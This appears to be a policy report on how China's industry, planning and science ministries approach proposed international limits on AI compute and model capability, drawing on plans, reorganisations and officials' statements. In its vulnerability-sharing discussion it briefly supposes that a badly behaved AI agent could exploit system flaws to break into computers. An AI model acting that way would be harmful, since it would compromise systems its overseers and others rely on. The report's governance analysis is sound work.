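# China's industrial and science ministries and international limits on AI

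## The three ministries and the kinds of limit at issue

Three bodies in Beijing do most of the Chinese state's work of developing and spreading artificial intelligence (AI): the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) and the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST). They draw up industrial plans, steer investment in data centres and run research programmes, and they treat AI as a source of growth and of independence from foreign technology. Scientists and governments have discussed international limits on AI, some of which would restrict how much computing power a country may use or how capable its models may become. China's government favours international talks on the subject. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, excerpted in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin,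 2024), supports discussions at the United Nations on an institution to govern AI, but this support does not commit any country to a ceiling on computing power or model capability.

The ministries that build China's AI industry have orders to increase computing power and model capability, which gives them one reason to resist a binding international limit on either. That does not show that any ministry has opposed a treaty. Their reason to resist also depends on the kind of limit, since a ban on one enormous training run would constrain planners much less than a ceiling covering every AI chip in the country.

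### What each ministry controls

MIIT is the industry ministry. Its official duties, translated by CSET (2022), a research centre at Georgetown University, include drafting industrial policy, setting technical standards, promoting domestic production of major equipment and representing China in international organisations for industry and telecoms. It leads on industrial uses of AI, according to Matt Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, a guide to the Chinese bureaucracy published after the US–China summit of May 2026. For instance, it is listed first among the agencies that issued the *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, a plan for using large models in factories, which CSET also translated. Besides promoting industry, MIIT co-signs China's main AI regulations, and its subordinate institutes test and certify AI systems.

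The NDRC is China's economic planner and the successor to the old State Development Planning Commission. It directs industrial policy and fixed-asset investment, according to the US-China Business Council's *National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC)* (2020). Its early role in AI was to build out the country's computing infrastructure through a scheme called "Eastern Data, Western Compute". After ChatGPT's release, by Sheehan's account, the leadership was alarmed at the American lead and asked the NDRC to coordinate AI policy across the government. Nobody announced this role, and Sheehan acknowledges that its mechanism and effectiveness are unclear from outside. Two signs of it are visible. The NDRC has been the second signatory of key regulations since mid-2023, and it now leads the execution of AI Plus, the August 2025 programme of the State Council, China's cabinet, to spread AI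 across the economy and public services. One of its tools is a voucher that subsidises computing power. At a press conference summarised by SESEC, a European project on Chinese standards, an NDRC official promised to keep issuing the vouchers.

The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) manages research programmes and scientific relations with other countries. It was probably the lead author of China's 2017 national AI plan, and its expert committees wrote early principles on AI ethics. When Britain invited China to the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, China sent Wu Zhaohui, a MOST vice-minister and former AI scientist. The ministry also funds joint research under intergovernmental agreements. Its *Guide to the Second Batch of 2026 Joint Research Projects* ties that funding to treaty obligations and to promises China's head of state has made abroad.

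Beijing instead sent Zhang Guoqing, the vice-premier who oversees MIIT, to the 2025 Paris AI summit. Sheehan's possible explanations include the summit's different emphasis, China's stronger engagement, and its leaders' feeling that the British invitation had come at the last minute. The choice may therefore not mean that industry was displacing science.

### The 2023 reorganisation

In March 2023 China's legislature approved a plan that moved powers among the three ministries. Xinhua's *China to restructure ministry in sci-tech self-reliance drive* (2023) gives the official reason. State Councillor Xiao Jie told lawmakers that China faced international competition in technology and "external containment and suppression", and needed a smoother chain of command for science.

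MOST gave up the most responsibility. The clause printed in People's Daily's *Restructuring the Ministry of Science and Technology* (2023) transferred planning for high-technology industry, guidance of the national high-tech zones and supervision of technology markets to MIIT. According to MOST figures cited in *Reorganization of China's Science and Technology System* (Naughton, Cheung and colleagues, 2023), 169 zones produced 13.3 per cent of China's GDP in 2020, and firms inside them accounted for 49 per cent of all company spending on research and development. *Chinese Government Restructuring Explained* (Huld, September 2023) reported that MOST's High-Tech Department also moved to MIIT. The department has since acquired divisions for "future industries" and "critical technologies", according to policycn's *industry ministry sets up high-tech department for future industries*.

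MOST also lost funding when it transferred four agencies that manage research projects. The largest, which had about 13 billion yuan to spend in 2022, went to the National Natural Science Foundation. MOST still administers the foundation, so part of what it lost was only direct control.

The NDRC gained a new subordinate body, the National Data Administration. According to DigiChina's *Translation* (2023) of the relevant clause, the new body took over the planning of "Digital China" and the sharing of important information resources from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. It took over the layout of digital infrastructure and the national big-data strategy from the NDRC itself. Part of data policy thus moved from an agency that had concentrated on regulating data to one whose job is to make data productive.

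In exchange, MOST moved closer to the Party leadership. The plan created a Central Science and Technology Commission, a Party body that decides national research strategy and the main research tasks, according to CSET's translation of the *Reform Plan for Party and State Institutions* (2023). All of MOST serves as the commission's office, according to NPC Observer (2023). Ding Xuexiang, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, chairs the commission.

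Opinions differ on whether this left MOST weaker. CSET's introduction to the translation calls the ministry "weakened". Naughton and colleagues describe a smaller budget but a higher-priority mission, and people in China have told Sheehan that MOST is now meant to resemble the White House science office. MOST is still responsible for international scientific cooperation and can brief the top leadership on where AI is heading. But it seems fairly clearly unable to deliver an international limit that restricts industry by itself, because MIIT and the NDRC control the policy tools for factories, data centres and investment. MOST has also lost influence over domestic rules. It had pushed for mandatory ethics reviews of sensitive research, but MIIT took the lead when these became a final regulation in 2025.

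### The other bodies

The ministries report to the State Council, the cabinet headed by the premier. The State Council is subordinate to the Party centre, meaning Xi Jinping, the Politburo and the commissions through which they direct policy. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs conducts AI diplomacy, and its Department of Arms Control coordinates the ministry's work on AI. The Ministry of Commerce handles trade and China's own export controls. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) writes and enforces most of the binding rules on AI inside China. The Ministry of State Security, the foreign intelligence service, helps test models for cyber risks.

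International talks bring many of these bodies together. When American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in 2024 for their first government dialogue on AI, the foreign ministry led the Chinese side. MOST, the NDRC and MIIT also took part, as did the CAC and the Party's foreign affairs commission.

### Compute, frontier models and export controls

"Compute" is the computing power used to train and run AI models. Training is the stage in which a model learns from data, and engineers measure it by the total number of arithmetic operations. Suppose a company links 10,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second, and keeps them usefully busy 40 per cent of the time for 100 days. The training run uses about 3.5 × 10^25 operations. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability of its time, and such models have generally needed very large training runs.

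Proposals for limits often focus on compute because it is easier for governments to control than data and algorithms, which are easily copied. As Sastry, Heim and colleagues argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), chips are physical objects, large clusters of them use a great deal of electricity, and only a few companies can perform the key steps in making them. The same features make compute attractive to a planner who wants more AI. The Chinese government's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) devotes a whole chapter to the supply of computing power, algorithms and data.

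Export controls also work through chips. Led by the United States, they restrict sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Washington imposes these controls without China's agreement, and they do not limit American use of the same chips. A treaty, by contrast, would need China's signature and would bind the United States as well.

### Five kinds of binding limit

A binding limit here means an international rule that states must obey and that restricts how much compute they may use or how capable their models may become. It could take one or more of the following forms.

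| Limit | The rule | What inspectors would have to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on a single training run | No developer may use more than a set number of operations to train one model | The size of each large run |
| Cap on national compute | No country may hold more than a set stock of AI computing power | The number and type of chips in the country |
| Capability threshold | No one may develop or release a model above a set level of ability, at least without permission | How well a model performs on agreed tests |
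| Timed slowdown | States halt or slow frontier development for a fixed period | That large-scale development has stopped or slowed |
| International licensing | Developers need an international agency's approval before training or releasing certain models | That no unlicensed project is under way |

A cap on the size of a single training run would affect different people than a cap on national compute. Under a limit of 10^25 operations per run, the owner of the 10,000-chip cluster could not legally carry out the 100-day run, but could still complete a permitted run every 29 days or rent the chips to hospitals and factories that want to use existing models. A cap on national compute would count all 10,000 chips regardless of their use. It would therefore affect the ordinary commercial use of AI that the NDRC and MIIT are trying to spread, while a cap on single runs would affect only the few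 laboratories that train the largest models.

Sastry and colleagues sketch ways to enforce a compute cap in hardware. One is to build chips that cannot link up in very large numbers. Another is to require several parties to consent before a risky run can start. They also note that any compute cap loses force as algorithms improve, because a fixed amount of compute yields more capability each year, and that some narrow but dangerous models need little compute.

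A capability threshold avoids that problem by measuring the model itself. Chinese and Western scientists endorsed a version of it in a 2023 joint statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, quoted by Wasil and Durgin. They recommended "red lines" that would oblige a developer to shut down any system that crossed them, and wanted developers to satisfy regulators beforehand that their most advanced models would not do so. The difficulty is in measuring capability. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI …* describes a domestic category of "covered frontier models" created by an American executive order in June 2026. Intelligence and security agencies set the threshold using classified tests of cyber ability. Two rival governments could hardly police a shared threshold that one of them kept secret. The same analysis finds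 no Chinese body with clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier models.

Licensing needs one of the other measures as a trigger, so that an agency knows which projects must apply. It also faces opposition well outside China. The American order only invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access before release, but some in the United States already see that voluntary review as the first step towards licensing.

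Most of what governments have agreed is much lighter. The Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which both China and the United States signed, recognises that frontier AI carries serious risks but restricts no model. Common testing standards and exchanges of incident reports are similarly light, as are the narrow confidence-building measures that Asia Society thinks the new US–China dialogue is more likely to produce than an arms-control treaty. Legal force is only part of the difference, because a treaty could require states to report every serious AI accident, or to register every advanced chip internationally, and still leave them free to build whatever they liked. A ministry could accept such duties without giving up any of its growth plans, though it might object to the disclosure.

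### Coordinating development and security

Chinese officials discuss these issues under a standing Party formula, 统筹发展和安全, "coordinating development and security", which calls for pursuing both aims together without sacrificing either. The phrase is common throughout Chinese administration, and even the Inner Mongolia Department of Finance (2026) includes it in the description of its duties. The word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", so it can refer to a model that escapes human control, a chatbot that produces forbidden political content, or a factory that depends on foreign chips.

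Officials can therefore use the phrase to support opposite priorities. For the CAC, security in AI has chiefly meant "content security", the political risk of what models produce, and the agency has responded by requiring registration and testing before release. Over the past two years or so, its concerns have widened to include cyber attacks and loss of human control. On this reading, development has to wait for a security check. The people who design China's technology drives often mean something else by security. Naughton and colleagues quote Huang Shoufeng of Xiamen University, who says the state's system of mobilising companies and laboratories to master key technologies has national security "as its highest objective". If the danger is dependence on foreign suppliers, building faster improves security, and a binding cap on compute would harm both development and security. An official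 worried about loss of control could cite the same phrase to support a capability threshold.

The balance between development and security has shifted over time, though the official language has stayed much the same. From 2020 to 2022 Beijing was disciplining its technology companies. According to Sheehan, the leadership reconsidered how much control it could risk after ChatGPT appeared, and the NDRC's rise in AI policy dates from then. In May 2026 the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT jointly issued opinions on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Trivium China, a research firm, noted that the opinions again paired faster development with stronger security. All three agencies could agree to that wording, but their priorities show in the measures attached to it, such as a subsidy for computing power or a test that a model must pass before release.

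## The ministries' case: AI as industrial growth and self-reliance

The ministries promote AI through plans that tell local governments, factories and power companies what to do. The plans are full of deadlines and numerical targets. They give their reasons only briefly and do not argue about treaties. Together with statements by Xi Jinping and other officials, though, those reasons make a coherent case. China's growth has slowed, AI might raise productivity in almost every industry, and the United States has tried to stop China from getting the most useful chips. On this view, slow development is risky because it would leave China poorer and more exposed to foreign pressure.

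### The AI Plus opinions

The leadership announced AI Plus at an economic policy conference in December 2024. In July 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, still called it a "policy meme", a slogan that helped officials mobilise resources but gave the ministries no defined tasks. The State Council assigned some tasks on 21 August 2025, in "opinions" addressed to every ministry and provincial government. Opinions of this kind are instructions, despite the name. CSET's English translation, *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* (2025), covers six areas in which the country is to use AI and eight supporting capabilities that it needs to do so.

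The first area is science and technology, where the State Council wants AI to speed up discovery and shorten the path from laboratory to market. It names biomanufacturing, quantum technology and 6G as fields to combine with AI. The industrial area covers factory work from design and pilot testing to daily operation, as well as crop breeding, farm machinery and services such as finance, law and logistics. Consumption includes connected cars, AI phones, robots and companionship apps. The fourth area, people's livelihoods, covers work, schooling and health care. Governance includes city services, bidding for public contracts, disaster warnings and environmental monitoring. The last area, global cooperation, covers open-source technology, help for poorer countries, and support for the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI.

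The best-known targets concern adoption. The "penetration rate" of new-generation smart devices and AI agents is to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. By 2030 the "intelligent economy" should also be a major source of growth. The aim for 2035, which has no numerical target, is for China to have fully entered a new stage of intelligent economy and smart society, in support of the Party's wider goal of basically achieving "socialist modernization".

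The State Council did not say what the 70 per cent is a share of, so the figure could refer to households, workers, companies or devices in use. The devices it had in mind include cars, phones, computers, robots, home appliances and wearables, which suggests that ordinary replacement of old phones and cars would help meet the target. The target measures how widely people use AI, not how capable the AI is, so China could reach it with models well behind the best in the world. It is less clear whether the wider programme needs frontier models.

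Responsibility for delivery is similarly spread out, and no single ministry is responsible for meeting the 70 per cent target. The NDRC coordinates, and every region and department adapts the programme to local conditions. Local governments had started before the opinions appeared. Carnegie cites Liaoning, an industrial province in the north-east, which planned an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027. Provincial officials have their own incentives to back AI projects, which can attract investment and show superiors that they are competent.

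The eight supporting capabilities are closer to the subject of international limits, because they include the inputs that a treaty would restrict.

| Capability | What the State Council ordered |
|---|---|
| Models | Research on theory and new architectures, more efficient training, and better tests of what models can do |
| Data | High-quality datasets, clearer property and copyright rules, and support for data labelling and synthetic data |
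| Compute | AI chips and the software to run on them, very large computing clusters, and a national network to share capacity |
| Applications | Pilot bases, shared platforms for whole industries, and more tolerance of failed trials |
| Open source | Open models and tools, with course credit for students who contribute |
| Talent | AI teaching at all levels, more freedom for young researchers, and share options to retain staff |
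| Policy and law | Long-term state and private capital, government purchasing, and work on AI legislation and ethics codes |
| Security | Work on hallucination, bias and opaque models, with risk monitoring, early warning and emergency response |

Security is therefore part of the programme, and an official worried about dangerous models could build on the monitoring and emergency systems the State Council asked for. But none of the eight orders sets a ceiling on compute or model capability. The State Council wants more compute and calls for faster breakthroughs in "ultra-large-scale" clusters. The order on models calls for better systems for assessing capability, which inspectors would also need to enforce a capability threshold, but the stated purpose is to help developers make each version of a model more capable than the last.

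### Orders to power companies and factories

On 4 September 2025, only two weeks after the State Council's opinions, the NDRC and the National Energy Administration issued a plan for the energy industry, available in English as CSET's *Implementation Opinions of the National Development and Reform Commission* (2025). By 2027 the industry is to make deep use of at least five specialised large models in areas such as power grids, electricity generation, coal, and oil and gas. It is also to identify at least ten demonstration projects that others can copy, explore 100 typical uses, and write or improve 100 technical standards. The goal for 2030 is for China's AI for energy to have generally reached a world-leading level.

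Under the plan, grid operators would use AI to forecast wind and solar output from weather models and to catch faults in equipment before it fails. Drones and robots would inspect remote power stations. In oil and gas, the NDRC wants AI to interpret seismic surveys and adjust drilling as it proceeds. Local energy departments and the big state-owned energy companies must set up working arrangements and provide resources. Money comes from central government funds, national research programmes and the capital markets, but the plan does not specify an amount for any of them.

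CSET notes that this plan covers the use of AI in the energy industry, but not how China will generate enough electricity for its AI industry. The two subjects overlap in places, since the NDRC also ordered joint planning of computing power, electricity and communications networks, a rising share of green electricity for computing centres, and research on small nuclear reactors to supply them. A national compute cap would be awkward for planners who have begun to design a power system around growing demand from data centres, because it would change the demand forecast as well as AI policy.

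MIIT's plan for manufacturing, the "AI + Manufacturing" opinions, followed on 25 December 2025. MIIT issued it with seven other agencies: the Cyberspace Administration, the NDRC, the education and commerce ministries, the commission that supervises state-owned enterprises, the market regulator and the National Data Administration. MOST was not among them, which fits its loss of industrial responsibilities in 2023. In CSET's translation, the opening passage calls the spread of AI through the economy a "key variable" that is upgrading industry and reshaping the global landscape, so the agencies were thinking about China's international position as well as its factories.

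By 2027 the ministries want three to five general-purpose large models in deep use across manufacturing, along with 1,000 industrial agents, 100 high-quality datasets and 500 typical applications. They also plan to foster two or three companies with enough global influence to dominate their "ecosystems", and to select 1,000 "benchmark enterprises" as examples for other companies. MIIT can meet this last target by choosing companies that already use AI well, so meeting it would not prove that manufacturing had become more productive.

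An appendix covers the industries one at a time, in unusual detail for a national AI policy. Steelmakers are to use models that adjust production settings and trace defects to their source. Textile mills should be able to monitor yarn tension to within microns and repair blemishes automatically. Drug companies are to screen candidate medicines by computer, and aircraft makers are to test wing and fuselage shapes in simulation.

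MIIT and its partners promote AI among companies in several ways. They encourage local governments to hand out vouchers for models as well as computing power. Large state-owned enterprises go first and offer their own operations as testing grounds, while a national AI investment fund builds up a stock of promising projects. But the agencies worry about pushing too hard, and they warn against "rat race" competition, in which too many companies crowd into the same business. They ask enterprises to develop complementary strengths instead.

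The programme was still expanding in late 2026. At a Chinese government press conference on 3 November, Wang Ruomeng, deputy head of the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology, set out the plan to 2030. The NDRC will first organise work on dangerous, dirty, tiring or difficult jobs, such as mining, working at height and disaster relief. It will then keep building national pilot bases in manufacturing, energy, transport and medicine, where companies can share computing power, models and data, and it will fill in the detailed plans for each major industry. Wang described the approach as letting practical applications pull technical innovation along, an industrial planner's view of AI progress that is rather different from a race to build the most capable model.

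### AI in the 15th Five-Year Plan

The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 gives these orders more political weight. The Party's Central Committee approved a proposal for the plan in October 2025, and the national legislature passed the detailed outline in March 2026. CSET describes the proposal as a highly authoritative list of priorities. The introduction to DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) on the plan notes that this is the first five-year plan since today's kind of AI arrived and since the United States and its partners restricted China's access to advanced chips.

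Besides the chapter on the supply of computing power, algorithms and data, the plan includes commitments on the underlying technology. AI News (2026), a trade publication, lists high-performance AI chips, the software to support them, new model architectures and the core algorithms beneath them. By including architectures, the plan covers how the next generation of models will work as well as how factories will use the present one. The International Energy Agency's summary, *15th Five Year Plan*, places semiconductors, industrial software and AI among the fields in which China wants breakthroughs to become more self-reliant.

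The plan calls for spending on research and development to grow by more than 7 per cent a year, the same minimum as in the previous plan. The consultancy Kreab (2026) compared the two plans and found that other targets had risen, from 12 to more than 22 high-value patents for every 10,000 people, and from 10 to 12.5 per cent of GDP for the digital economy. The GDP target refers to the core digital industries, according to Policy Circle's *China’s 15th Five-Year Plan bets on tech-led global power*, so it leaves out most of what a steelworks or hospital might gain from using AI. Policy Circle also cites a Reuters count of more than 50 mentions of AI in the plan.

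The tone has also become more confident. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports a pledge to use "extraordinary measures" to lead in AI, quantum technology and other advanced fields. The researcher Meicen Sun recalled that five years earlier Chinese science policymakers still felt they were catching up and mainly wanted to avoid falling too far behind the United States. Confidence could make a government more willing to accept limits, since it has less to fear from a pause, or less willing, if it thinks it can win. The plan's wording does not settle which, but a pledge of extraordinary measures to become a leader fits the second possibility better.

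### Export controls and the drive for self-reliance

The United States imposed its main controls on AI chips in October 2022. At the time they looked like a major and perhaps existential threat to Chinese AI. According to Carnegie, the effect was modest at first because Chinese companies had stockpiled chips and Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, designed new ones that complied with the rules. Washington tightened the rules in October 2023 to cover those chips too. A year later the US Treasury completed restrictions on American investment in Chinese AI.

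In January 2025 the Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Framework, which would have extended export licensing requirements for advanced chips to most of the world. In April the Trump administration restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had made for China under the earlier rules. It dropped the framework in May and reversed the H20 restriction in July. In December Trump said Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers.

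Chinese planners may care as much about reversals in American policy as about the restrictions themselves. A factory or data centre lasts for years, and its managers cannot rely on chips that a foreign president may cut off in April and restore in July. Even a generous American policy would not solve this problem, because it could also be reversed.

At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi called for China to master high-end chips and basic software and to build an AI system that was "independent and controllable". One contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech read it as a direct response to American policy and to the threat of falling behind, which the leadership probably saw as existential. Helen Toner of Georgetown University, writing in the same forum, was struck instead by how consistent the speech was with earlier Party statements on AI.

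Toner's point is a useful check on the claim that export controls caused China's drive for self-reliance, which began before them. Made in China 2025, the industrial strategy of a decade ago, aimed for China to supply 70 per cent of its own semiconductors by 2025. Estimates for 2024 put the figure at about 30 per cent. The controls made self-reliance more urgent and gave its supporters a better argument. If Washington lifted them in exchange for a treaty, the ministries would probably still pursue self-reliance, though they would lose that argument.

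The present effort is broader than earlier ones. MERICS (2025), a German research institute on China, thinks China is arguably the first country to attempt a national AI "stack", meaning its own version of every layer from chips through programming frameworks to applications. The layers depend on one another. A Chinese chip is of limited use if developers have written their software for Nvidia's chips, so the State Council paired support for AI chips with support for the software around them.

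MIIT's manufacturing plan set a deadline of 2027 for China to have a "secure and reliable supply" of core AI technologies. The agencies promised to support work on high-end training chips, chips for running models on devices, AI servers, operating systems for cloud computing, and the fast connections that let many processors work as one. Those connections matter a great deal for a country with weaker chips, because it can make up some of the difference by linking more chips together. A compute cap enforced in hardware might restrict these same connections.

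New domestic equipment often fails because no one wants to be the first customer. The ministries have tried to address this with existing policies that favour the first units or batches of a new product. The NDRC's energy plan gives priority under one such scheme to AI equipment for the energy industry, and MIIT's plan calls for large demonstration projects to stimulate demand. Neither plan closes the market to foreigners, and MIIT and its partners encourage foreign-invested companies to develop generative AI in China. Self-reliance in these documents means being able to manage without foreign suppliers, which doesn't rule out buying from them.

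### Why falling behind counts as a security risk

Economic growth is the most immediate reason for the ministries' stance. According to Carnegie, when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, China's growth for the year was about 3 per cent, property investment was falling, and some local governments could not pay salaries. Youth unemployment reached 21.3 per cent in June 2023, and the government then stopped publishing the figure for a time. AI was therefore attractive as a way to raise output across the economy, which had little to do with competition in AI itself.

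In *Chinese Assessments of AI*, Arcesati and Creemers comment on translated official texts from this period, including remarks by MOST's Wu Zhaohui. In Arcesati's reading, Beijing regards AI as a way to transform the economy and make China more competitive, and sees its greatest promise in better manufacturing. MIIT officials spoke in similar terms. In August 2023 China Daily (2023) quoted Sui Jing, the head of the ministry's cybersecurity administration, describing innovation as the fundamental driving force. Sui's job was security, so the emphasis was not limited to officials who promote industry.

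Employment is a more awkward part of the case, because AI can remove jobs as well as create them. The State Council acknowledged this in the AI Plus opinions. It ordered training in AI skills and the use of AI to assess risks to employment, and asked officials to steer innovation towards fields likely to create jobs. It also singled out posts with labour shortages and dangerous working conditions for the use of AI. Wang's list of mining, work at height and disaster relief follows the same logic, since these jobs are among the easiest to justify automating.

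China's ageing population strengthens the labour argument. The opinions do not set out a demographic case at length, but they include AI for elder care, health management, assistance for disabled people and jobs that employers struggle to fill. As the workforce shrinks, each worker has to produce more if incomes are to keep rising, and fewer carers have to provide more care for older people. Delaying AI would then be harmful even if China had no foreign rival. This is a fairly strong argument for spreading useful AI, though it depends on AI raising productivity as much as the planners expect.

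The ministries' case rests on growth that they expect from AI, and there is reason to doubt that this growth will come. In 2025 Carnegie found that many AI applications were struggling to make a profit, unlike the mobile payments and online shopping that had driven the previous wave of Chinese technology. Venture capital for Chinese AI start-ups fell by nearly half in the first quarter of that year compared with a year earlier. Some of the present activity depends on state-owned companies and local governments that want to please Beijing and have stepped in despite heavy debts.

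Foreign pressure turns the economic argument into a security argument. A rival that can cut off China's chips might later use a lead in AI to gain advantages in industry, intelligence or war, and China would have fewer means to respond. At a Beijing technology fair in 2023, Gao Lei, a senior official at a company run by the Ministry of Public Security, said that technology had become "the main battlefield of international geopolitics" and accused the United States of escalating its suppression of Chinese firms, SecurityWeek reported. Gao did not speak for MIIT, the NDRC or MOST, but the reasoning is close to Xi's call for an independent system, and it explains why an official might regard a slowdown as dangerous in itself.

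Chinese writers have a phrase for this, 不发展是最大的不安全, literally "not developing is the greatest insecurity". The phrase does not mention AI. The earliest use that this report can tie to AI policy is the headline of an article by the legal scholar Zhang Linghan about the new rules on generative models, published in the business magazine *Caijing* on 14 July 2023. Carnegie describes the wording as common in Party circles, so Zhang probably did not coin it. Its first speaker is unknown, and no evidence links its origin to any of the three ministries.

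In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration published a draft of its generative AI rules that would have made companies guarantee the truth and accuracy of all their training data and everything their models produced, which was effectively impossible. Scholars objected in public, and companies including the search firm Baidu lobbied quietly. The final version appeared on 13 July and was much more supportive than observers had expected, according to Jia and Wang (2023), in *China's new regulation over Generative AI is less stringent than previously known*. The day before, Premier Li Qiang encouraged the big technology companies, and the NDRC endorsed several of their projects, including some in AI.

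Zhang's headline was therefore about domestic regulation, where Beijing could correct a mistake within three months. To correct a mistake in a treaty, it would need the agreement of other governments, including the one that controls chip exports. An official who accepted the saying in 2023 would have at least as much reason to apply it to an international limit, unless the limit addressed a danger they considered greater than falling behind.

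## What the ministries have said about international AI rules

The ministries wrote those plans for officials and companies in China. Their ministers and spokespeople talk to foreign governments about open-source models, common technical standards, help for poorer countries and, since the summer of 2026, shared warnings about AI incidents. The ministries favour international rules in general terms, but they neither supported nor opposed a ceiling on compute or model capability in their main public statements of 2025 and 2026.

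### The Ministry of Science and Technology

MOST's best-known appearance in AI diplomacy was at the Bletchley summit in November 2023, where Wu Zhaohui spoke for the whole Chinese government. China's signature on the summit's declaration is therefore better evidence of the government's position than of the ministry's.

Beijing had published its Global AI Governance Initiative shortly before the summit, and China (2025) later submitted the same text to a United Nations panel on science and technology. In the opening lines the government described AI's risks as hard to foresee and asked countries to treat development and security as equally important. It called for open, fair and effective governance, reached through dialogue between countries. "Equally important" is perhaps a little firmer than the usual formula about coordinating the two, but it gives negotiators no guidance for when they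 conflict.

On 5 May 2026 another MOST vice-minister, Chen Jiachang, spoke at a meeting of the Group of Friends on International Cooperation in AI Capacity Building at UN headquarters in New York. "Capacity-building" is the UN's term for the training, equipment and advice that help countries use a technology. China and Zambia co-chaired the meeting. More than 120 representatives of over 50 countries and international organisations took part, according to Fudan University's *Thematic Meeting of the Group of Friends on International Cooperation in AI* (2026).

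Chen told the meeting that China was promoting global AI governance within the UN framework. China Daily's *China Calls for Stronger Intl Cooperation on AI* (2026) reports that Chen cited as evidence a resolution on AI capacity-building, which the General Assembly had adopted by consensus. Chen also promised that China would continue its open-source approach and build a platform for countries to learn from one another. The published accounts of the speech do not mention frontier models, dangerous capabilities or restrictions on developers.

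The UN speech dealt with some countries having too little AI, a very different subject from Bletchley's. *China calls for stronger cooperation over AI* (Zhang, 2026) places the speech in the context of "widening global capability gaps". The change does not prove that MOST had lost interest in frontier risk, because the meeting's theme was the use of AI to build engineering capacity and a compute cap would have been off topic.

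Some American analysts saw more ambition in the speech. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, describe Chen as championing China's part in UN-led frameworks that determine how countries build and use AI. They place the speech in a wider campaign to win influence in developing countries, but allow that China's engagement may have been more performance than substance. They worry that Chinese rules will spread and shut American companies out of markets. Whether China would accept a limit on its own models is a separate question, and Chen's reported words do little to answer it.

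### The National Development and Reform Commission

The NDRC is mainly a domestic planner, but in the past two years it has said more about international AI rules than MOST has. At first it talked mostly about sharing technology. On 29 August 2025, eight days after the State Council issued the AI Plus opinions, Zhang Kailin of the NDRC's innovation and high-technology department told a press conference in Beijing that China would help other countries adapt its open-source models. In the excerpt carried by CCTV+'s *China-AI/Global Cooperation* (2025), Zhang said the aim was to open up basic resources and make AI easier to adopt.

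Wang Ruomeng, from the same department, gave a broader account at a Chinese government press conference in Shanghai on 7 July 2026. Wang listed five lines of work for the AI industry up to 2030. In order, they were independent innovation, including research on models, computing power and data; practical applications; closer cooperation among companies, universities and regions; openness; and safety. Under openness, Wang promised that China would take an active part in international governance.

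The order may mean little. The dangers Wang named are more informative: misuse of data, deepfakes and leaks of private information. A cap on the largest training runs would do almost nothing about these, because existing models can already cause all three. Wang also said that humans must remain in control of AI, which could cover much graver dangers, but did not connect this to any international measure.

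#### The cooperation plan of July 2026

Ten days later, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, the NDRC and other departments issued an Action Plan for AI Cooperation and Development. Xinhua's *China issues action plan on AI cooperation, development* (2026) summarises its eight areas, from data and computing power to rules, safety and ethics. The plan itself is short, and most of its proposals are offers to cooperate. It includes no cap, capability threshold or licensing scheme.

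The proposals on computing power would expand it rather than cap it. The NDRC wants to connect countries' AI computing facilities, provide affordable computing services to developing countries and build infrastructure that runs on green energy. If other governments accepted the offer, they would have a stake in a growing supply of Chinese compute. A limit on China's total computing power would then affect its customers abroad as well as its own companies.

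The NDRC proposed joint work on international standards and a mechanism to make different countries' standards compatible. Its safety proposals include sharing information about cyber threats, cooperating in emergencies, and researching ways to make AI more transparent and easier to explain. It also suggested that countries write common safety guidelines for open-source AI. This matters for frontier models because a developer who has published a model's weights (the numbers that hold what the model has learned) cannot take them back. Guidelines could specify what developers should test before publication. The NDRC did not say whether any test result should stop them from publishing.

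#### The July and November press conferences

At a Chinese government press conference on 31 July, the NDRC's spokesman, Jiang Yi, compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. Jiang asked for a system to monitor risks, issue warnings and respond to emergencies, in remarks reported under a headline about speeding up an AI Law. Jiang also presented good economic news. The AI industry was growing by more than 30 per cent a year, according to China Daily's *AI Trumpeted as Powerhouse of China's Economic Development* (2026), and companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI had released open-source models with around a trillion parameters.

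The commission's fullest statement on international rules came from Wang on 3 November 2026. Wang told the Chinese government press conference that several AI safety incidents had occurred around the world that year, and that a Chinese model had recently helped to deal with an international emergency. The published remarks do not identify the emergency. Wang drew the conclusion that no company, industry or country could solve AI safety alone, and then called for:

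- global governance rules, which countries would develop through multilateral bodies
- closer coordination between national systems of regulation
- joint research on safety standards
- shared notices of vulnerabilities, warnings of risks and responses to incidents
- more trust between countries in one another's AI systems.

The request for vulnerability notices is the most concrete. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker, or a badly behaved AI agent, can use to break into a computer system. If one country finds such a flaw and tells the others, they can repair it before someone exploits it. Sharing these notices would not slow the training of any model, but governments would still give something up, since their intelligence agencies may prefer to keep useful flaws secret.

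"Global governance rules" is much vaguer. The phrase could include a binding limit on frontier models, or it could mean only common standards and an exchange of warnings. Wang did not say whether the rules should be binding or whom they should restrain. Compared with July, the remarks put much more weight on accidents that cross borders. This may not reflect a change of mind, since Wang may have been answering a question about the year's incidents.

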